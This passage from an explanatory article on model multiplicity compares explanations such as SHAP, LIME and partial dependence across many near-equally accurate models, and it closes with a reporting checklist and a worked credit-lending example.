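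Groups can also reflect differences in accuracy. In a study of Brazilian electricity demand, 82,114 of 100,000 models met a tolerance of 7% average error, and the less accurate ones formed separate groups. At a tolerance of 5%, 4,064 models remained, and the researchers found the resulting groups more meaningful. Reports should therefore show each group's average accuracy.

Grouping the explanations lets experts reject one group without rejecting the rest. When Zuin and Veloso studied defects in stainless steel, metallurgists found that following some models would have meant using so much carbon that the product would no longer have been the intended type of steel. Averaging over all the models would have mixed this unusable advice with the useful patterns.

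### Averaging curves across models

*Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026) averages partial dependence curves instead of attributions. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software typically trains many models and returns the best one. The study keeps every model within 5% of the best, computes each model's curve for a feature, and averages the curves point by point.

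The study tested these averages on artificial data with known true curves, using three formulas at three noise levels each. For regression, the median distance from the true curve was 0.150 for the average and 0.218 for the best model. For classification, the medians were 0.042 and 0.052. The average was closer in all nine settings for both tasks, although sometimes only slightly, as in one regression setting where the distances were 0.109 and 0.111.

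A likely reason is that averaging cancels some of the models' errors. The average curve is also the partial dependence curve of a model that averages the models' predictions, and such a model often predicts better than its members. In Laberge and colleagues' example, the average of the five networks had a test error of 0.42, while the individual networks ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. The study doesn't compare the average curve with the curve of a single model that predicts equally well. That comparison would show whether averaging has any benefit beyond better prediction.

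The study adds a 95% interval by resampling the models and recomputing the average. This interval describes uncertainty about the *average* curve, not the spread of the models, so it narrows as the number of models grows. For the 100 models that refuse the applicant, the interval for the attribution to debt would be about 0.16 to 0.24, but no model falls inside it because each model's attribution is either 0 or 0.40.

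With very few models, the interval is too wide to be informative. The study's coverage rate is how often the best model's curve lies inside the interval. With three models, one resample in 27, or 3.7%, consists entirely of the lowest curve, and another 3.7% consist entirely of the highest. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it includes all three curves, and the best model's curve is almost guaranteed to fall inside. The same happens with two models. In the study's real regression datasets, coverage averages 99% for the 11 sets with two or three models and 52% for the 21 larger sets. High coverage in a small set therefore doesn't show that its models agree.

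The 5% tolerance also means different things on different datasets. On the financial dataset numerai28.6, the best model had an AUROC of 0.531, where 0.5 is random guessing. A model 5% below that scores 0.505, so the set may include models that have learned almost nothing.

### What agreement is evidence for

Researchers often want to treat an explanation that good models agree on as a fact about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% of them treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data behind it. In leading journals, the figure was 16.1%.

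They then tested whether explanations recover true relationships, using 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 cases each. The datasets differed in the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of nonlinear terms and interactions. On each dataset, they compared ten models whose accuracies were within 3% of one another. In one dataset with 20 features, one model ranked a feature first and another ranked it eleventh.

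*Explanation agreement* is the average Spearman correlation between the models' feature rankings, and *prediction agreement* is how often two models predict the same class. *Strength alignment* is the Spearman correlation between a model's feature ranking and the ranking from the true formula. *Direction alignment* is how often a change in a feature moves its attribution in the same direction as the true outcome. The table shows how strongly agreement correlated with alignment across the datasets.

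| Explainer | Type of agreement | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanation | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Prediction | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanation | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Prediction | 0.131 | 0.023 |

When models agreed on the ranking, the ranking was usually closer to the truth. Agreement was much less informative about direction, and agreement on predictions was almost uninformative about the ranking. Averaging the ten models' explanations improved direction alignment for SHAP, but the explanations for some datasets were still poor.

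Some relationship between agreement and truth is inevitable, because models that contradict one another can't all be right. If m models' rankings have an average pairwise correlation of r, their average correlation with the true ranking can be at most

√( (1 + (m − 1)r) / m )

For ten models, this limit is 0.53 when r is 0.2 and 0.95 when r is 0.9. Most of the rankings must therefore be far from the truth when agreement is low. They can be close to it when agreement is high, but ten models can also agree on a wrong ranking.

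Whether agreement is good evidence depends on whether the models make independent mistakes. Suppose each model's list of importances is the sum of the true list, an error that all the models share, and an error of its own. If the three parts are unrelated and the true importances have variance 1, the correlations are:

| Variance of the shared error | Variance of each model's own error | Correlation between two models | Correlation with the truth |
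|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the models agree most and are furthest from the truth. An analyst who sees only the third column would trust the wrong set of models.

Wang and colleagues' simulations contain little that could cause a large shared error, because the outcome follows a formula based on recorded features, with random noise, and all the cases come from the same process. Real data often lack an important feature. Suppose that losing a job causes people to default, that the lender doesn't record job losses, and that people who lose their jobs apply for more credit. Every accurate model will then use the number of recent applications, and more data will strengthen the agreement, even though persuading people to apply less often would not prevent defaults.

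Zuin and Veloso describe a case of biased training data. They trained models to detect COVID-19 from blood counts, then tested them on 11,116 blood counts from 2019, taken from people who had been tested for influenza and other viruses. All of these should have been classified as negative for COVID-19, but models trained only on COVID-19 data did not consistently do so. Adding cases of other viruses to the training data improved the results. Training 100 more models on the original data would probably not have revealed the problem, because that data lacked those cases. Experts found it by asking whether the models could distinguish COVID-19 from other respiratory diseases.

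When retrained models agree on an explanation, that is good evidence that the next model trained the same way will agree too. If different kinds of model also agree, the explanation is less likely to result from the peculiarities of one kind. All the models could still share an error, so a claim about the world needs evidence free of the suspected error, such as data from another source or an experiment that changes the feature. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

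### A reporting checklist

A reader who wants to judge a claim about many models' explanations needs the following:

1. **Purpose.** The decision that the explanations will inform, and whether the claim concerns one model, future models or the world.
2. **Models.** The kind of model, how many the analyst trained or found, and what varied between them.
3. **Selection.** The performance measure, the tolerance, the size of the selection data and the number of models kept.
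4. **Predictions.** How often the kept models disagree, and which inputs the comparison of explanations covers.
5. **Explainer.** Its settings, the background data and the number of explainer seeds.
6. **Measure.** The measure of difference, when the analyst chose it, and its chance level.
7. **Sources of difference.** The noise floor and the parts due to training seeds and training data, with an interval that resamples whole models or training samples.
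8. **Behaviour.** What happened to the predictions when the analyst changed the disputed features.
9. **Summary.** The agreed statements, the number of dissenting models, any groups with their accuracies, and what changes at a larger tolerance.
10. **Shared errors.** Missing features, biased samples or other faults that could affect every model.

### An example report

The following report is for an imaginary lender. An applicant it refused has asked for the reasons, and the lender wants to know whether those reasons would change when it next retrains its network.

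The lender drew 20 separate training samples of 3,000 past customers and trained five networks on each, with different seeds. Before looking at any scores, it set a tolerance of one percentage point below the best network's accuracy. The best network was 81.6% accurate on 10,000 other customers, and 94 of the 100 networks were within the tolerance.

For 19% of 2,000 new applicants, at least two networks made different predictions. A random pair of networks disagreed on 4%. All 94 networks rejected the applicant who asked. The lender compared two networks' explanations only for applicants for whom both made the same prediction.

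The lender explained each network's predictions with KernelSHAP, using one saved background of 500 past applicants and two explainer seeds per network. It had chosen top-4 overlap as the measure because its letters give four reasons. With 12 features, the overlap expected by chance is 33%.

| Explanations compared | Average top-4 overlap |
|---|---|
| Same network, different explainer seeds | 94% |
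| Different networks from the same training sample, different explainer seeds | 81% |
| Networks from different training samples, different explainer seeds | 72% (95% interval 68% to 76%) |

Of the 28 points of missing overlap in the last row, 6 come from the explainer, 13 from the training seed and 9 from the training data.

To test whether differences in attribution matched differences in the networks' behaviour, the lender took pairs of networks with different attributions to debt for 500 applicants and reduced the debt by a fifth. The network with the larger attribution showed the larger drop in predicted risk 83% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

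After averaging over explainer seeds, debt ranks first among the applicant's reasons in all 94 networks. Income and missed payments are also in the top four in every network. The remaining top-four reason is length of credit history in 61 networks and recent credit applications in 33. These two groups of networks average 81.1% and 81.0% accuracy, respectively. Widening the tolerance to two points includes all 100 networks and leaves the three agreed reasons unchanged.

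The lender can give debt as the main reason and expect it to remain so after retraining. Debt is the main reason in all 94 networks, but these come from only 20 independent training samples, so the main reason could still differ in up to about 14% of future samples. The letter should state that the fourth reason depends on which network the lender uses. These results do not show that paying off debt would make the applicant less likely to default. All the networks were trained on applicants the lender had accepted, so they may share any error that this selection causes.
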